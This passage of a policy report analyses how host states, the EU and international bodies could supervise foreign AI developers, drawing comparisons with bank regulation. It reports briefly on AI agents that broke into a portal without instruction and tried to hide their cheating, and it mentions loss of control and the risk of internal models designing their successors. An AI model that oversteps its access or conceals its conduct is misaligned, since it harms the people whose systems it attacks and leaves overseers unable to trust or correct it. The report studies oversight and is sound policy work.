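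| European Commission | Serious incidents involving its most capable models | Ask questions, with no enforcement powers until 2 August |
| Australia | Nothing under an AI law | Investigate under general criminal and privacy laws |

Mehta notes that in the United States, neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing centre has a mandate to collect compulsory incident reports. California's law covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating might have counted, but a lawyer could argue either side.

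OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A report would therefore have been due around 25 July, a week before the Commission's enforcement powers began. An association of small technology companies complained that Europe's response to the break-in "has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's first questions followed in late August.

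Australia was in a weaker position. Its breach-reporting laws apply mainly to the organisation whose systems or data are affected, so the victim had to report and OpenAI did not. Australian criminal law on hacking also requires that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult to show when nobody told the agent to break in. The government's new AI Safety Institute can test models and give advice, but it cannot give orders to a foreign company such as OpenAI.

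Neither victim had to be an OpenAI customer to be harmed, and the portal would have been no safer if Australia had banned ChatGPT the year before. A host state can ban a dangerous product from its market, but the ban does not stop an agent from attacking over the internet from servers in another country. To prevent such attacks, the host state has to change what the developer does in its home state.

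### What a host supervisor can threaten

A host state's main leverage is its market. The EU can restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so selling little in Europe does not reduce the fine. These threats have had some effect. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, although xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign.

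Larkfield's case shows when the threats stop working. Suppose that fixing the flaw would cost state A 100 in total, of which the company itself would bear 70. Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of 1,000 and makes a profit of 40 in each of the host states, B and C.

| Threat | Cost to Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover | 30 |
| Exclusion from B | 40 |
| Exclusion from both B and C | 80 |

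Only the joint exclusion would cost Larkfield more than the fix, so the hosts need to act together. Even then, Larkfield may refuse to comply because it doubts they would carry out the threat. If B's hospitals and businesses gain 100 from using the model and expect 80 of harm from it, B would be 20 worse off without it. The threat of a fine is more believable because B's customers would keep the model, but Larkfield would rather pay a single fine of 30 than spend 70 on the fix. The hosts would need penalties that keep growing until the company complies, like those the ECB can impose on banks.

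Developers can also threaten to keep their products out of the regulator's market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. Withholding a popular product puts pressure on the regulator's own government, as do American tariff threats.

Fines are also difficult to collect from a company with no assets in the host state. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have together fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, and the Dutch authority complained that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct. A large AI developer with European customers has much more to lose, but it too could ignore a fine if it decided to leave the market.

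### What the EU requires of foreign banks

Bank regulators have dealt with this problem by making foreign banks set up local companies that the regulators can control. Since the end of 2023, a non-EU group with at least two EU institutions and €40 billion or more in EU assets has had to place those institutions under an EU parent company, or in some cases two. The parent must meet EU capital requirements, so European authorities have some money within reach if the home state refuses to help in a crisis. The United States has had a similar rule for large foreign banks since 2016.

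A bank can meet a rule requiring a local subsidiary on paper and still run everything from abroad. After the Brexit vote, banks in London needed a licensed company in the euro area to keep serving customers there. Some planned to sign contracts through a new subsidiary and immediately pass the risk back to London, where the traders would stay. The ECB warned that it would not accept empty shell companies.

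The ECB then examined how 264 trading desks at the foreign banks' subsidiaries were organised. Andrea Enria, then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reported in 2022 that about 70% of the desks passed their risks on to another part of the group. The ECB singled out 56 desks as important enough to require action. It wanted the banks to have senior traders and proper risk controls for these desks in the euro area, so that the local company could manage its own risks if the group got into trouble.

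The AI Act's equivalent is much weaker. A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documentation and cooperates with the AI Office. The representative need not employ any engineers. Some developers have substantial European offices, but the law does not require anyone there to understand or control the model.

Lawmakers could apply the ECB's test to AI by asking what the local company can do without permission from headquarters. A developer's Dublin office might, for example, need staff who can read the security logs, answer the AI Office's technical questions and shut down the service in Europe. The developer could also keep money in the EU to cover fines and compensation. These measures would give the supervisor better information and make its orders easier to enforce, but they would give it no control over training runs in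 Texas.

### Why a model is hard to divide

A host supervisor can require a foreign bank's local subsidiary to hold enough capital for its own risks, because the subsidiary has its own loans and capital. An AI model has no comparable local part. A copy of its weights in Dublin has the same flaws as a copy in Virginia because both came from the same training. Requiring the developer to keep a copy in Europe would help European testers, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights.

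Developers can train models outside their home state. Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the American rule of November 2026 was partly meant to stop this, as Lau and colleagues explain. A country with large data centres can therefore have leverage over a foreign developer even if few people there use the developer's models. It could allow data centres to operate only if they give inspectors access. But a developer can move later training runs elsewhere, so countries that compete for data centres have the same reason to be lenient as states that compete for headquarters.

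#### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act binds companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the results of their AI systems (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*). It is much less clear how far the Act covers models that developers never release. Mehta concludes that tools built purely for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime.

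The answer depends on how the developer uses the model:

- **A model on sale in the EU.** The Act's duties apply, and they should cover risks from the developer's own use as well. One of the models in the July break-in was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, so the Commission has a good argument there.
- **A model in training for later release.** The Commission thinks the duties for the most capable models begin during development, though it has little leverage before the launch.
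- **A model for internal use only.** The Act's preamble leaves out models used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

If a developer uses an unreleased model to write the code for a chatbot that it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to the product. That argument is much weaker if the developer uses the model only to design the model's successor, which is the use that worries many safety researchers most.

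Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring a company to report on the more capable models it uses internally before it can offer any model in the EU. This need not create much new work, because the largest developers already have to send California summaries of their risks from internal use, and the EU could ask for the same documents. The requirement would still not reach a developer that sold nothing in the EU.

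### Designs that reach beyond one region

Most international agreements on AI do not bind companies at all. The OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations are addressed to governments, which may ignore them, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI that would be legally binding, but none of its signatories had ratified it by March 2026. Four other designs would each need consent from different people:

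| Design | Who would have to consent | What it could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards with peer review | Home governments, which would have to put the standards into law | National rules and how authorities apply them |
| Certification of countries | Enough importing countries, and any home state that wants a certificate | A country's system for overseeing developers |
| An international inspectorate | Every state with a site to inspect | Data centres, chips and training records |
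| The UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, which has already created it | Public evidence, and whatever companies and governments offer |

#### Standards with peer review

The Basel Committee relies on home authorities to apply its banking standards, and experts from other countries review and grade the result. Mehta proposes a similar arrangement in which the AI Office, the British AI Security Institute and an American agency would collect reports on internal models in a common format. B might then learn of a problem at Larkfield much sooner, but it could not order Larkfield to fix it.

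Peer review has limited power over large members. In December 2014, Basel Committee reviewers called the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU kept several of the exceptions they had criticised. Peer review of AI supervision would face a further problem in the United States, which has no federal AI supervisor to assess.

#### Certifying countries

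Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets common standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. Each country would still supervise its own developers, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter private laboratories.

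The other states could begin without the home state's agreement. If A failed to get a certificate, Larkfield would lose its customers in B and C and would have a reason to lobby for stricter supervision at home. The Financial Action Task Force uses a similar method against money laundering by publishing a list of countries with serious weaknesses. An IMF working paper from 2021 estimated that being on the list reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

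But those countries have mostly been small or poor. The United States has never been on the list, although reviewers in 2016 found serious gaps in its rules on who owns companies. It could easily be spared under an AI regime too, because refusing it a certificate would mean giving up most of the best models. The threat to withhold chips is also weak, since American companies design the most advanced ones. The Netherlands could add some pressure by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines, but it would have to accept a serious conflict with Washington. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI, so a government could exempt a disputed project by moving it into its defence ministry.

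#### An inspectorate

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers four possible institutions. One would set standards for advanced AI and might check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and compare a developer's records with the computing power it had used. Of the four designs, this one could reveal the most about models that a developer never releases.

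International inspection also requires the most cooperation from the home state. IAEA inspectors work under agreements with each country, and a country can end its cooperation. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only where they choose to. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, the United States and China would probably claim the same privilege, and inspections would be strictest in countries that have no frontier developer.

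Rivals have sometimes accepted inspection when both sides gained from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement that let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile sites. Those inspectors could count missiles, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look identical to one serving ordinary customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see the software and logs, which contain the secrets each side most wants to keep from the other. Engineers are working on ways to verify a training run without revealing the model, but no government has yet relied on these methods for a treaty.

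#### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI needs the least consent because it only assesses evidence. The United States voted against the appointment of its 40 members in February 2026, and the panel began work anyway. It published its brief on the OpenAI incidents on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned in the brief that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. The panel has also listed options for governments but cannot require them to choose one.

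The panel cannot demand a developer's logs, and its brief came two months after OpenAI had traced the break-in to its own agents. Companies may become less candid if they learn that candour leads to critical reports. Governments may also ignore the panel's findings or pressure the members they nominated.

The panel's findings could still help a supervisor that lacks the home state's cooperation. If the panel warned that a type of internal test was unsafe, B and C could require Larkfield to show that it had stopped using that test before allowing its next model onto their markets. A's government would find it harder to dismiss this as protectionism if scientists from many countries, including A, had signed the warning.
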